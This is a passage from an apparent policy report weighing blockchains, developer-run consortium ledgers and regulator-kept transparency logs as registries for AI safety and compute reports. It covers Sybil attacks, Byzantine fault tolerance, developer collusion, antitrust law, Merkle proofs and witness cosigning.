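A forged report would go through the same five steps. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to create accounts without registration or identification as a characteristic feature of cryptocurrencies. Dogwood could therefore generate a new pair of keys, name the account "Cedar" and report that Cedar-5 had answered 30 of 40 questions dangerously. The signature would match the key, so the validators would confirm the entry.

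Cedar could similarly help itself by inventing ten "independent evaluators" that all find its model harmless. In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) favour using blockchains as permanent public records of AI accidents, but they warn that one person can easily control many accounts and appear to be many people.

Proof-of-work and proof-of-stake don't prevent this kind of Sybil attack. They limit an impostor's influence over the order of entries, but only the fee limits how many reports an impostor can file. At 2.3 cents per report, someone could add 100,000 false reports to a year's 216 genuine ones for about $2,300.

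Readers could protect themselves by ignoring every entry not signed by a known developer or evaluator. But someone would then have to maintain the list of keys and remove lost or stolen ones, so the registry would again have a body that decides whom to admit. Companies could instead publish their keys on their own websites, but readers would then depend on the organisations that register and certify web addresses, and would still have to decide for themselves which evaluators to believe.

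The usual objection to certifying identities in large systems is that it takes too much work. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but in practice somebody has to check identities manually or in person. For six companies and perhaps a few dozen evaluators, this might take a few days.

With a reliable list of identities, the registry could also limit each organisation to one vote as a validator. It would then not need mining or stake to prevent Sybil attacks, because strangers couldn't vote. Fees and deposits would be unnecessary too, since they would only protect against people who had no part in the registry.

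Both kinds of ledger require trust in someone. In *Open Matters*, a report for the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, Van Valkenburgh (2016) writes that users of an open ledger must trust unknown third parties who have money at stake. Users of a closed ledger must trust whoever admits the members, as well as the members' honesty and cybersecurity. But on Ethereum, an open ledger, validators hold their stake in ether, which would lose value if payments went wrong but hardly any if an AI safety report went missing. Their stake therefore protects the safety reports only indirectly, because the reports share a ledger with the payments.

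### Mistakes and leaks are permanent

A new entry can correct a wrong figure, but leaks are harder to fix. Suppose the evaluator accidentally attaches the 40 questions about pathogens, along with Cedar-5's three dangerous answers. In a consortium, the members could agree to delete the attachment and keep only its hash, although each would have to trust the others to do it. On a public chain, thousands of computers around the world would already have copies. Witt, Teles Fortes and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that every node on a chain like Ethereum must store all the information, and that no central entity can correct mistakes.

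In 2016, most Ethereum users adopted new software to undo a large theft, but a minority refused and the ledger split in two. The new software changed who owned the money but left the record of the theft in place. An evaluator could hardly expect users to do the same for one leaked report, and it wouldn't make the answers secret again.

Filers could avoid most leaks by putting only hashes on the public chain. But then somebody else would have to store the reports and decide who may read them, so most of the registry's work would happen off the chain.

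### The filers a closed registry might refuse

The best argument for openness is that a closed registry may turn away the people with the most important information. Allen and colleagues note that public blockchains are designed to stay available even when an adversary controls some of the validators, and that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade. Van Valkenburgh compares open blockchains to the early internet, where people could build things without asking permission. Whistleblowers, independent evaluators, developers outside the cooperating countries and volunteers in decentralised training networks might need the same freedom to file. Most of them need open filing, which a registry with six known validators could also offer.

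An employee at Birch might have evidence that the company left out a bad test result. On a permissioned ledger, validators that included Birch could refuse the report or try to find out who sent it. On a public chain, Birch couldn't easily block it. But the employee would have to get ether, often from an exchange that checks customers' identities, and readers would have little reason to believe an anonymous account. California already has to accept incident reports from the public, without a ledger. The employee mostly needs the right to file, protection from retaliation and perhaps proof that the evidence wasn't made up recently. To get that proof, the employee can already put a hash of the evidence on a public chain and reveal the evidence later, wherever the registry is kept.

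An independent evaluator needs a rule requiring validators to include its report, and a signed receipt to prove any violation. If the validators refuse to give a receipt, the evaluator can publish the report's hash on a public chain. That would prove the report existed by then, but not that the evaluator had submitted it to the validators.

The case for open validation is stronger for a developer outside the cooperating countries. Such a company might want to show what it had trained without asking a rival government for permission. Open filing would allow that, but the company might still fear that validators in those countries would later remove its entries. A public chain that no single government controls would offer some protection, although Bitcoin's largest pool is American and Fortune counts the second largest, AntPool, among the Chinese companies that used to dominate the industry.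 A closed registry could achieve a similar balance by including a validator from the developer's own country.

Decentralised training networks may have no company that could register. Participants in many places contribute chips and train a single model over the internet. Allen and colleagues write that the industry has focused on showing that this is feasible, and that its cost compared with centralised training has not yet been quantified.

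So far, these runs are small by regulatory standards. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model with 10 billion parameters, was trained on a trillion tokens (fragments of words). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10²² operations. Covenant-72B, which an open network presented in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is about a twentieth of the European threshold and one two-hundredth of the Californian one. Two models are too few for a reliable forecast, but if such runs continued to grow at the same rate, one would reach the European threshold in early 2028.

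A registry could accept a compute report from any participant in such a network. Networks that pay participants through a blockchain already have public records of those payments, which could help a regulator check these reports. The participants wouldn't need to validate Alder's or Birch's entries.

### One hash a day

A closed registry can also gain some of a public chain's permanence through anchoring, in which its operators regularly publish a hash of the whole registry on the public chain, for instance every evening. The hash is 32 bytes long and by itself reveals nothing about the reports. At the prices above, a year of daily anchors would cost about $8, or about $2,500 under the assumptions of Bindschaedler and colleagues.

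The registry can compute the hash with a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash is left. Someone can then prove that one of a year's 216 reports belongs to the tree with only that report and at most eight other hashes (256 bytes), without showing the other 215 reports.

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system of this kind for logs of what AI agents do, and attacked a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. Hash chains and Merkle trees detected every edit, deletion and reordering, but none of the forks, in which the operator creates a second, internally consistent version of the log. With anchoring added, the system detected all ten forks. This follows from the design, since a forked log has a different hash, but it shows that anchoring mainly helps against equivocation.

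Suppose the registry includes the evaluator's report on Cedar-5 on 20 March 2027 and anchors its hash that evening. In 2029, Cedar disputes the report in court.

| Claim in court | Does the anchor prove it? |
|---|---|
| The report existed by the evening of 20 March 2027 | Yes |
| The copy in court is identical to the one from 2027 | Yes, if the hashes match |
| The evaluator wrote the report on 20 March | No, it could be older |
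| The evaluator is the author | No, that depends on the signature and on who holds the key |
| The registry received no other reports on Cedar-5 | No |
| Cedar-5 really gave three dangerous answers | No |

An anchor can't restore a lost report either. If every copy disappears, the hash shows only that something existed. The registry's operators could also rewrite the current day's entries until they publish the evening's hash, unless the filers have kept receipts. And they could skip a day's hash, so somebody has to check that the anchors arrive on time.

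Readers also need to know which account on the public chain belongs to the registry. Otherwise its operators could anchor two histories from two accounts and choose which one to show each reader. If both anchors come from the same account, Bindschaedler and colleagues count the earlier one as valid and the later one as evidence of misbehaviour.

The hash doesn't have to go on a blockchain. Garfinkel mentions newspapers as an alternative, and WikiLeaks has posted hashes of documents on Twitter before releasing them. In at least one case, the documents it released didn't match the hashes, which showed that someone had changed them. Outside witnesses who countersign the registry's hash could serve the same purpose.

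Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a public chain justified when the parties haven't agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. When they have, a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. Six developers and their regulators could probably agree on one, so anchoring would mainly benefit outsiders who had no part in that agreement, such as a foreign government or a court many years later.

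## What would a consortium ledger run by the developers themselves do?

In a consortium ledger with one vote per member, each of the six developers would run a validator and keep a full copy of the registry. A report would enter the record once enough of the six had signed it. No company could quietly rewrite an old entry, because the other five would still hold the original. The developers could set up such a ledger by contract, before any legislature acts.

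The developers would first have to decide how many signatures an entry needs. If it needed signatures from all six companies, any one of them could stop the registry by switching off its machine. If it needed only three, two groups of three could approve different versions of the same entry without anyone lying.

### One liar among four

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it might do anything, including staying silent or sending different messages to different participants. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals, some of them traitors, who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger. A ledger has Byzantine fault tolerance if its honest validators can agree on new entries despite a certain number of Byzantine participants.

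Suppose a ledger has three validators, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and Cedar is dishonest. Approval can't require all three signatures, because Cedar might never sign, so two have to be enough. Cedar then signs one version of an entry with Alder and a different version with Birch. If messages between Alder and Birch are slow, each sees two valid signatures and accepts a different version.

Adding a fourth validator, Dogwood, solves the problem. Approval now takes three signatures, and any two groups of three validators out of the four share at least two members. Only one of those two can be Cedar, and the other is honest and won't sign both versions.

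The same reasoning gives the general rule for n validators, of which up to f may be dishonest:

1. Approval can require at most n − f signatures, because f validators may never answer.
2. Two groups of n − f validators have at least n − 2f members in common.
3. All f dishonest validators might be among those common members, so there must be at least f + 1 of them to guarantee an honest one.
4. Therefore n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

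A quorum is a group large enough to approve an entry. In *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Malkhi, Nayak and Ren (2019) call the first requirement quorum availability and the third quorum intersection. The rule assumes that messages may be late by an unknown amount, so nobody can tell a silent liar from an honest validator with a bad connection. Cachin and Vukolić note that, under that assumption, no protocol can tolerate more liars.

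Working protocols need more than one round of signatures. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi (2026), in *SoK*, describe the steps in Tendermint, which many proof-of-stake chains use:

1. The validator whose turn it is proposes an entry.
2. The others check it and broadcast a first vote, which means that they would support it.
3. A validator that sees a quorum of first votes broadcasts a second vote and "locks" on the entry. It won't support a different entry in that place unless it sees that a quorum has since moved on.
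4. A validator that sees a quorum of second votes treats the entry as final.

If the validator whose turn it is to propose a block does nothing, the others wait for a set time and the turn passes to the next validator. If too many validators are unreachable, the ledger stops instead of splitting in two. In one test with 128 validators around the world, each block took about 2.5 seconds. If a registry gets an entry every 41 hours, a lawyer at each company could read every report before signing.

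### What two or three developers could do together

Six developers can tolerate one dishonest member, since tolerating two would take seven validators. Four signatures are enough to approve an entry, because any two groups of four share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. Tendermint is stricter and requires more than two-thirds of the votes, which means five out of six.

| Validators | Signatures to approve an entry | Refusals that block it | Double signers who could approve two histories |
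|---|---|---|---|
| 6 developers | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 developers | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 developers and a regulator | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 developers and 13 outsiders | 13 | 7 | 7 |

When four signatures are required, three developers acting together can block any report. If Cedar persuades Alder and Birch not to sign anything that contains the evaluator's report on Cedar-5, only three possible signers remain, and the report never enters the registry. One or two developers can only delay a report by leaving it out when it is their turn to propose, because an honest developer will include it on a later turn.

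Two dishonest developers can get conflicting versions of a report approved. Suppose Elm, working with Fir, signs two versions of a report on its own model, one with three dangerous answers and one with none. Elm and Fir approve the first version with Alder and Birch, and the second with Cedar and Dogwood, so each version has four signatures. This works only while the two honest pairs can't compare the versions they approved, because Elm's and Fir's signatures on both identify them. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* calls such a pair of conflicting signed messages a "Proof-of-Fraud", and anyone can check it. For a related protocol, *Permissionless Consensus* (2023) proves that any such split exposes validators with at least a third of the votes, which among six equal developers means at least two.

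The evidence is less conclusive if Elm and Fir spread their votes over two rounds. They could help approve the first version in round one, then ignore their locks and help approve the second in round two, without ever signing two versions in the same round. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi call this "amnesia" and note that Tendermint doesn't punish it, because the signed votes alone don't prove it. Other protocols close this gap, so the developers should insist on one that does.

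They could also make splits much harder by waiting. Malkhi and colleagues describe a protocol in which readers accept an entry only after allowing enough time for any conflicting signature to reach them. If every message arrives within 12 hours, a wait of one day is enough. The honest pairs would discover Elm's two versions before anybody relied on either. An AI registry could ask its users to wait a day, which would be impractical for a payment system.

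Waiting doesn't help against developers who refuse to sign, and refusal leaves much weaker evidence. Alder, Birch and Cedar can say that the evaluator's report never reached them, or that the other three are causing the blockage. An outsider sees three companies accusing three others. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and two colleagues, 2025) proves that if the culprits behind a blockage may make up half of the validators, no protocol that stays consistent when messages are late can guarantee to identify them.

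Malkhi and colleagues assume that dishonest validators usually want to split a ledger so they can spend the same money twice, and have little reason to halt the ledger because they earn fees while it runs. In an AI registry, these incentives are probably reversed. Elm would gain little from two versions of a report, since somebody will eventually compare them, but a test result kept out of the registry might stay unknown for years. This favours requiring four signatures instead of five, because two companies could block a report if five were required.

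### A regulator as the seventh validator

With a regulator as the seventh validator, the registry could tolerate two dishonest members, and approval would take five signatures. Any two groups of five out of seven have at least three members in common, so approving two histories would require at least three members to sign both. But three developers could still block a report.

The regulator would make it easier to identify who blocked a report, because three blockers out of seven validators are a minority. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's protocol lets validators blame those who prevent progress, and it can identify at least some of the culprits if they are fewer than half of the validators and the network is reliable more than half the time. The developers would have to agree on a deadline for including every well-formed report, because without one, refusing to include a report wouldn't break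 any rule.

The regulator would have only one vote out of seven, so any five developers could approve an entry without it. The members could require the regulator's signature on every entry, but the regulator could then block reports on its own, which a foreign developer might find hard to accept.

### When the developers all want the same thing

All of these results assume a limit on how many validators misbehave, but none of them shows why the limit should hold. Cachin and Vukolić write that the platforms they reviewed assume validators fail independently, and that this justifies simply counting failures. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that the assumption is unsafe when the validators are language models, because models from the same family may make the same mistake. Independence is also doubtful for six companies in the same business.

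Suppose each of the six developers would want to suppress 5% of safety-test reports. If they decide independently, at least three will want to suppress the same report about 0.2% of the time, which is once every seven or eight years at 60 reports a year. If instead the same 5% of reports embarrass the whole industry, all six will want to suppress about three reports a year, even though each company is as honest as before.

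More validators help only if they come from outside the industry. To tolerate six dishonest developers, the registry would need 3 × 6 + 1 = 19 validators, 13 of them outsiders, and each entry would need 13 signatures. The outsiders could then approve every entry by themselves, so there would be little point in having the developers as validators.

Validators can also fail together for technical reasons. If Alder and Birch run their validators in Cedar's data centres, one break-in could disable all three, and a bug in software that all six validators use could disable them all. The members could list which validators might fail together, as *Federated Byzantine Quorum Systems (Extended Version)* (2018) describes, instead of only counting failures. Cachin and Vukolić suggested in 2017 that such rules could follow the power structure in a consortium's legal agreement, although no platform they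 reviewed offered this. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) describes a model in which each participant decides which others it distrusts, so a regulator could disregard any entry that only Cedar and its tenants had approved.

However, rivals have a reason to expose each other. If the evaluator's report embarrasses only Cedar, the other five may win customers by letting it through. Three developers can keep a report out of the registry, but if all six have received it, keeping it secret requires all six to stay quiet, since any one of them could give it to a journalist. Confidentiality rules would weaken this protection, as would any technical method that hides reports from rival validators.

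Developers in a consortium could stay silent about each other's bad results for fear of retaliation. If Birch publicises Cedar's bad result in March, Cedar will look closely at Birch's results in May. In Tendermint, the threat of retaliation is supposed to keep validators honest, because a proposer that leaves out another validator's vote, and so perhaps deprives it of fees, can expect the same treatment later. AI companies do sometimes publicise their competitors' misconduct. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that Chinese laboratories had been copying their models' abilities by training on the models' answers. But those laboratories had taken something from them and weren't fellow members of a consortium.

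Rivalry therefore helps protect a report about one company's failure from being blocked, especially when the others have nothing similar to hide. It gives much less protection to a report that a simple trick defeats the safety training of all six models, or to one that might lead Congress to limit everyone's computing. The developers could also avoid embarrassing reports without blocking any, by agreeing on a format that leaves out the fields likely to embarrass them.

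Compute reports raise fewer worries of this kind, because each developer files its own and its rivals would want to read them. A consortium might handle those 156 reports a year quite well but still judge poorly which outside evaluators' reports to accept.

### Admitting and expelling members

The usual protocols need a fixed list of validators and leave it to people to decide how the list changes. The industry already disagrees on who belongs in such a group. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which AI companies share safety information, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six companies signed the White House accord, and only four of them are Forum members. Just Security notes that the Forum doesn't include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any start-ups.

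If the four signatures that approve an entry could also change the membership, the founders could quickly lose control of the registry. Four developers could expel Elm and Fir. The remaining four would then need only three signatures, so three of them could expel the fourth. A sensible charter would require more votes to change the membership than to approve a report, and perhaps the consent of a regulator or an independent board. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, a platform for building consortium ledgers, records members' votes on such changes in the ledger, so later readers can see who voted for each expulsion.

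A consortium could automatically suspend a developer for double signing, since anyone can check the proof. It would need to hold a hearing on accusations of blocking, because an honest company might have lost its connection. With no stake to confiscate, the consortium would have to rely on its contract and the courts for any further penalty.

If Elm bought Fir, it would have two of the six votes, enough to approve two histories by itself. The charter should therefore give each corporate group one vote, much as California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's.

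A company that leaves the consortium still has its old key. If four founders left, whoever held their keys could sign a false history branching off from when all four were members. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe the same problem in proof-of-stake, where it is called a long-range attack and penalties don't deter it because the signers have already withdrawn their money. Anchoring the registry's hash somewhere outside the members' control could protect against this.

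Letting developers file without being validators would make disputes over membership less harmful, and it would also reduce the legal risk.

### What competition law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by their effects on competition.

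Two Supreme Court antitrust decisions are relevant to membership. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Court ruled against a news agency whose by-laws let member newspapers obstruct the admission of their local competitors. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buyers' cooperative had expelled a shop, and the Court held that this wasn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A voluntary AI registry that few people consult could probably choose its members fairly freely. But if insurers or government buyers required a registry entry, a start-up that couldn't file would have a much stronger case.

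Safety isn't a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), it held an engineering society liable after people connected with one manufacturer used the society's safety code to make a competitor's product look unsafe. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), nearly all the antitrust experts consulted opposed a special exemption from Congress for safety cooperation between AI companies, although many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One mentioned the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

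Exchanging information can be illegal too, particularly if it helps competitors coordinate. Birch's compute report lists 25,000 chips for fourteen days, or 8.4 million chip-hours. A rival that assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour can estimate that Birch spent about $17 million. A series of such reports may also reveal when the next model is likely to appear. Companies that had secretly agreed to limit their training could use the registry to check that everyone was complying.

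Some people want companies to be able to agree openly to slow down. In an essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A registry could help with the verification, but the agreement itself might be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow their development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their complaint relies largely on public statements by the companies' leaders, and shared compute records would give future plaintiffs more evidence.

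Developers have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on this in December 2024, and asked for comments on possible new ones in February 2026. Just Security reports that fear of antitrust law has limited even the exchange of security information. For example, members of the Frontier Model Forum have discussed how to detect the copying of their models, but not how to counter it. But Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

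A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would clarify part of this. It would let companies exchange information about serious AI risks in good faith, if they did so only to reduce those risks. Recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. Cedar's report on pathogen questions would probably qualify. Birch's compute report might not, because the protection for sharing information doesn't cover exchanges of price or cost information. It also doesn't cover boycotts, so it wouldn't protect members that joined to shut out a rival.

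The administration seems unsympathetic to broader exemptions. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. But those companies want permission to slow development together, which is much more than a registry needs. The developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it would currently challenge a plan. The review often takes months, which Just Security considers too slow for urgent threats. The delay would matter less for a registry, which would take months to build anyway. But the letter wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. A law that required developers to file would protect them better, because they would be obeying the law instead of agreeing among themselves.

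### Why earlier consortia closed

Several groups of competitors have built shared ledgers, and some of the best-known have closed. The shipping company Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens in 2018 to share shipping documents and data among carriers, ports and customers. Two of Maersk's largest competitors, MSC and CMA CGM, joined in 2019, although Ledger Insights' *IBM, Maersk shutter shipping blockchain TradeLens* reports that many people had expected competitors to stay away. TradeLens had not become commercially viable when Maersk and IBM announced its end in November 2022. Maersk's Rotem Hershko said that the platform worked, but that "the need for full global industry collaboration has not been achieved", in a statement quoted in FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering*.

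About a dozen banks, including HSBC and Deutsche Bank, owned the trade-finance platform we.trade together with IBM. It lost about €8 million in 2020, according to The Block's *Banks prepare to liquidate Irish blockchain venture, Independent.ie says* (2022). In May 2022, it announced that it would close. The company said that transactions were growing too slowly to make the business sustainable and that the shareholders couldn't agree on new investment, according to Wass (2022), writing for S&P Global.

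Wass found similar problems elsewhere. The Marco Polo Network, another trade-finance platform, gave up its blockchain-based payment product because too few companies wanted it. David Sutter, its chief product officer, said that the banks had designed a product for banks that their corporate customers didn't need, and that the technology wasn't the problem. MonetaGo, which helps banks detect when somebody borrows twice against the same invoice, had built a blockchain system in India but decided that a blockchain would be too slow and expensive for its global platform.

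Companies have a reason to blame the market instead of their own product or their quarrels, and we.trade's shareholders declined to give Wass more details. Still, all the explanations include the platforms' failure to attract the many paying customers they needed. This would be less of a problem for an AI registry, because six developers and a few evaluators could provide all of its entries and it wouldn't have to make a profit.

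The disagreement over money at we.trade is more worrying. The company's owners were large banks that could easily have covered a loss of €8 million, but they didn't agree to keep funding it. Frontier developers could also easily afford a registry, but they might lose interest as quickly as the banks did once it began to publish results they disliked.

The Canton Network shows that a ledger run by competing institutions can last at least a few years. More than 30 companies, including Goldman Sachs, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Börse, helped launch it in 2023 to handle trades in financial assets. Each institution keeps its own ledger, and a shared layer coordinates transactions between them. A non-profit foundation whose members include banks and technology companies sets the rules for taking part. By the definitions used here, the shared layer is closer to a consortium ledger, although the network's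 supporters call it a public blockchain.

Canton is still younger than we.trade was when it closed. It also has income that an AI registry would lack, because users pay a fee for every transaction and the network rewards its operators with newly issued coins. Fees on 216 reports a year wouldn't pay for much unless they were very high. New York divides the cost of administering its disclosure statements among the large developers. That arrangement would suit a registry better, since no company could stop paying just because it disliked a report.

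## What would a log kept by one regulator or neutral operator do?

A regulator, or a neutral body such as a standards institute, could keep the registry itself, so that the registry wouldn't depend on six rivals staying interested. The operator would admit the filers, order the entries and store the record. Developers would submit reports but not validate entries. This would be a private ledger even if anyone could read it.

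An ordinary database could do most of this. The regulator could give each developer a login, keep backups, restrict who opens which report, and delete pathogen questions that an evaluator attached by mistake. For every submission, the regulator could also send a signed receipt containing the report's hash. If the regulator later lost or changed Birch's figures, Birch could take the report and the receipt to court.

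The receipt doesn't help if Birch and an official both want the figure changed. Suppose Birch reported a running total of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a friendly administrator lowers it to 0.9 × 10²⁵, just under the European threshold. Many databases keep a history of changes, but an administrator with enough access can edit that history too, leaving outsiders with nothing to compare the altered record with. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) notes a similar weakness in checksums stored with AI audit records, since a privileged operator can rewrite a record and recompute its checksum.

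A transparency log gives them something. It is an append-only log kept by one operator, with proofs that let outsiders detect deletion or alteration.

### Eight reports in a tree

The proofs come from a Merkle tree, the structure that also produces the daily hash for anchoring. Suppose the log holds eight reports. Reports 1 to 6 are compute reports from the six developers, report 7 is the outside evaluator's report on Cedar-5, and report 8 is a safety-test report from Alder. The operator builds the tree in four steps:

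1. It hashes each report, which gives h1 to h8.
2. It hashes neighbouring pairs. Together, h1 and h2 give h12, and the other pairs give h34, h56 and h78.
3. It hashes pairs of those results, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes these two together to get a single hash, the root.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify such a tree for website certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. Before hashing, they put one byte in front of an entry and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. Their rules also work when the number of entries isn't a power of two. A tree of 216 reports would hold 128 on the left side and 88 on the right.

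An inclusion proof shows that a particular report is in the tree. An insurer with a copy of report 7 needs three more hashes: h8, h56 and h1234. It hashes the report to get h7, then combines h7 with h8 to get h78, h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678 to get a root. If that root matches the one the operator published, report 7 is in the log.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the insurer kept the root from the day before, when the log held only six reports. That root is the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator now sends h1234, h56 and h78. The first two reproduce the old root, and all three reproduce the new one. If somebody had changed Birch's figure in report 2 overnight, h1234 would be different, and nobody could feasibly find three hashes that reproduce both roots.

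The operator also has to sign the root, together with the time and the number of entries, in a short statement called a signed tree head. Laurie and colleagues require a newly dated tree head at regular intervals, even if no new entries have arrived. If an AI registry issued tree heads daily and the developers all filed their compute reports on the same day each fortnight, most tree heads would repeat the previous day's root.

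| Entries in the log | Inclusion proof, at most | Consistency proof, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 hashes (96 bytes) | 4 hashes (128 bytes) |
| 216 (one year) | 8 hashes (256 bytes) | 9 hashes (288 bytes) |
| 1,080 (five years) | 11 hashes (352 bytes) | 12 hashes (384 bytes) |
| 10,000 | 14 hashes (448 bytes) | 15 hashes (480 bytes) |

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a working log of AI agents' actions and reports inclusion proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which confirms one of the figures above.

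The short proofs are mostly a convenience for an AI registry. The hashes of all 1,080 reports from five years would take up about 35 kilobytes, so any reader could download them and recompute the whole tree. Short proofs matter much more for logs of website certificates, which can hold tens of millions of entries.

### Two versions for two readers

The operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. Suppose the regulator wants to hide the report on Cedar-5 from the public without alarming the evaluator that filed it. The regulator shows the evaluator a log that contains the report and everyone else a log that doesn't. It signs tree heads for both and extends both over time. Inclusion and consistency proofs succeed within each log, so neither the evaluator nor the public notices the deception.

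Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get around their checks this way, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Proposals for logging AI systems have the same gap. Beshane and Zhang both say their designs need outside comparison to rule out forks. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves a property called "non-equivocation", but the theorem shows only that two different histories can't end in the same hash. An operator could still equivocate by signing two histories with different final hashes.

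Readers can expose the second version by comparing tree heads. Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator has produced two versions of the log. Comparing tree heads is hard to organise among billions of web users, but six developers could email each other the latest one every evening. But these emails wouldn't protect an insurer or a foreign court, because the operator could show the developers one version and outsiders another.

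Witnesses make the comparison useful to everyone. A witness is an outside party that countersigns the state of a log, and readers accept only tree heads that enough witnesses have signed. The process is simple enough to automate:

1. The operator sends the witness its new tree head and a consistency proof from the last one that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and confirms that the proof starts from the tree head it remembers.
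3. It checks the consistency proof.
4. It signs the new tree head and remembers it for next time.

An honest witness that has signed a tree head with the Cedar-5 report will never sign a later one without it. But its signature can't rule out a second version of the log that this witness hasn't seen. Readers can guard against this by requiring signatures from several witnesses. If they require four out of five, two versions would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

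| Witnesses | Signatures readers require | Double signers needed for two versions | Absences that stop new tree heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

These figures hold only if all readers rely on the same witnesses. If American readers trusted one group of witnesses and European readers a completely different one, the operator could show Americans and Europeans different versions of the log. The registry should therefore publish one list of witnesses and one rule for how many must sign. Sigsum, a system for logging signatures, already has published policies of this kind. Each policy in Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* lists the keys of the logs and witnesses, along with a quorum rule for the signatures.

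The arithmetic is similar to that for a consortium's validators, but a witness has much less power. It needs to see only hashes, so it can't tell which report is about Cedar. If it found out another way and wanted the report removed, it would have to refuse to sign every later tree head too, because they all include the report. In the consortium, three developers could quietly leave out one report and sign everything else.

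### Who could be a witness

Rival developers are obvious candidates for witnesses. Each would want to know if the regulator was rewriting the record to favour a competitor, and they wouldn't have to show each other anything, because witnesses don't read the reports. They would be less reliable if the regulator and the whole industry wanted the same report to disappear, because if all five witnesses were developers, they could sign both versions of the record.

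Foreign regulators would protect best against pressure from the operator's own government, which could order domestic companies and universities to sign. But foreign regulators might stop signing for political reasons, so the registry shouldn't require any particular regulator's signature.

Auditors will already be working with the developers under the White House accord. The developers pay them, but that would matter less here than in an audit because a witness exercises no judgement. Universities have no obvious stake in the record, but one could lose interest once a grant ends or the responsible professor leaves.

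A sensible rule could require signatures from four of six witnesses, including at least one from outside the operator's country. At least two witnesses would then have to sign both versions for two conflicting versions of the log to be approved. If the witnesses were two developers, two foreign regulators, an auditor and a university, the developers couldn't approve a second version by themselves.

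The registry might not have to build any of this from scratch. The website transparency.dev describes OmniWitness, a network that watches several existing logs, including those for Go programming language modules and Android software. Its volunteers had trouble keeping their software and lists of logs up to date, which led to a specialised device called ArmoredWitness. The workload is tiny, and IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that the company has tested one of its witnesses with 50,000 logs, although its production witness was still under construction.

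Witnesses don't keep the reports, so they can't restore them if the operator loses its data. Someone else, such as a second authority, has to hold full copies. Witnesses also don't check what the entries contain. Monitors do this by downloading new entries and looking for anything unexpected. Every developer should at least monitor the log for its own reports and for any reports in its name that it never filed.

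### When the operator refuses a report

Witnesses cannot force the operator to accept a report. If the operator ignores the evaluator's submission, each new tree head is still consistent with the one before, so the witnesses sign it.

Website certificate logs handle part of this problem with signed receipts. When an operator accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise to add it to the log within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay. Google's Chrome browser allows a newer type of log at most one minute. For an AI registry, 24 hours would be enough. If the evaluator submitted its report on Cedar-5 at noon on 20 March 2027, the operator would have to add it by noon on 21 March.

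| What the operator does | What the evaluator can show |
|---|---|
| Sends a receipt and adds the report | The receipt and an inclusion proof |
| Sends a receipt but doesn't add the report | The receipt and a tree head from after the deadline that doesn't include the report |
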